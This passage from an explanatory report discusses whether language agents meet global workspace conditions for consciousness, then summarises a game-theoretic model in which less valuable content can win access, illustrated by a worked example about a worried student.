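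Other published accounts are stricter. Patrick Butlin and colleagues (2023) require a workspace of limited capacity and a broadcast to all modules. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a capacity limit would be easy to add. They consider a broadcast to every module unnecessary, and their workspace sends nothing back to perception. Rosa Cao (2022) defends the view that the relevant functions are so rich that only a brain could perform them. That view would exclude language agents however their programs were arranged.

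The small-network argument also applies to the design. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a five-neuron network that comes close to meeting their conditions. They suggest that it might lack something else that is required, such as thought, agency or a point of view, and argue that language agents either have these or could easily acquire them. This helps to distinguish language agents from the five-neuron network, but, as with other such repairs, the added requirement may explain more than the workspace does.

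Another objection is that researchers developed workspace theory to distinguish conscious from unconscious processing within a person, while Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use it to distinguish conscious systems from unconscious ones. Something that all people share may also be necessary for consciousness, as oxygen is for a flame in the example of the matches. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are sympathetic but ask critics to name a plausible requirement that language agents lack. The request is fair, although failing to name one is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

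### When the most useful content loses

A competition can produce a clear winner without selecting the content that would help most. Drousiotis, Spirakis and Nikoletseas (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations of Competition for Conscious Access*, give the example of a student trying to solve a mathematical problem while worrying about an upsetting conversation. The problem may be more important to the task, but the worry may be easier to amplify. They call it "capture" when the less valuable content has the better chance of access. Their paper is a preprint with no record of peer review, and it contains theorems about a model but no experiments.

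In the model, each module has a content with a fixed value and sets its level of effort in amplifying that content. The content's score is its value plus this effort. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities of access. The larger its parameter γ, the more sharply it favours the higher score and the closer the contest comes to winner-take-all. (The paper calls it β, which stands for inhibition in this report.) Each module receives a benefit if it gains access, but incurs a penalty for its effort either way. The modules needn't deliberate, since "effort" may stand for attention or recurrent amplification.

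Drousiotis and colleagues look for a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, a set of efforts at which no module could do better by changing only its own. They assume that the benefits are bounded and that each cost function is twice continuously differentiable, never decreases and is strongly convex, with a marginal cost that grows without limit. Let M be the number of modules, B the largest benefit, and m the lowest value that the second derivative of any cost function takes. Their results imply that the contest has exactly one such equilibrium if

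m > γ²B((M − 1)/4 + 1/(6√3)).

With two modules and a benefit of 1, a single equilibrium is guaranteed if m exceeds about 0.35γ², where γ is the sharpness of the contest. Doubling the sharpness quadruples the required m, so the guarantee is harder to obtain as the contest approaches winner-take-all. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a sharper contest may still have only one equilibrium.

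In the student's case, suppose the problem has a value of 0.6, the worry has a value of 0.5, and each has a benefit of 1. An effort of e reduces the problem's net benefit by e² and the worry's by only e²/4. If γ is 1, the condition holds. With no effort on either side, the problem would gain access 52 per cent of the time. In equilibrium, the problem's effort is 0.12 and the worry's is 0.49, and the worry gains access 57 per cent of the time.

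If γ were below about 0.27, the problem would keep a slight advantage. Drousiotis and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists for two modules with quadratic costs, and that capture occurs above it. Sharper competition can therefore help the less useful content, because it increases the reward for being easy to amplify.

Something similar can happen in the accumulator. In the earlier example with β = 2, the unit with an input of 1 beats the one with 0.9. But the second unit wins if extra self-excitation lowers its net leak from 1 to 0.2. The network still has a single winner, and an observer who saw only the outcome might assume it had the stronger evidence.

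Drousiotis and colleagues also prove that no rule for a single slot can both always select the best content and be robust to small changes in the scores. Near a tie, a tiny change can force a rule that always selects the best to switch completely from one content to the other. A softer rule avoids the switch but sometimes selects the worse content.

The Conscious Turing Machine has a partial remedy for capture. Each processor learns to raise its weights when it loses with information it rates as more valuable than the winner's, and to lower them when it wins with information that turns out to be less valuable. Baars requires positive feedback from the receivers, which could have a similar effect because a content that was easy to amplify but useless to them would not stay in the workspace. Both remedies depend on other processes that can evaluate contents.
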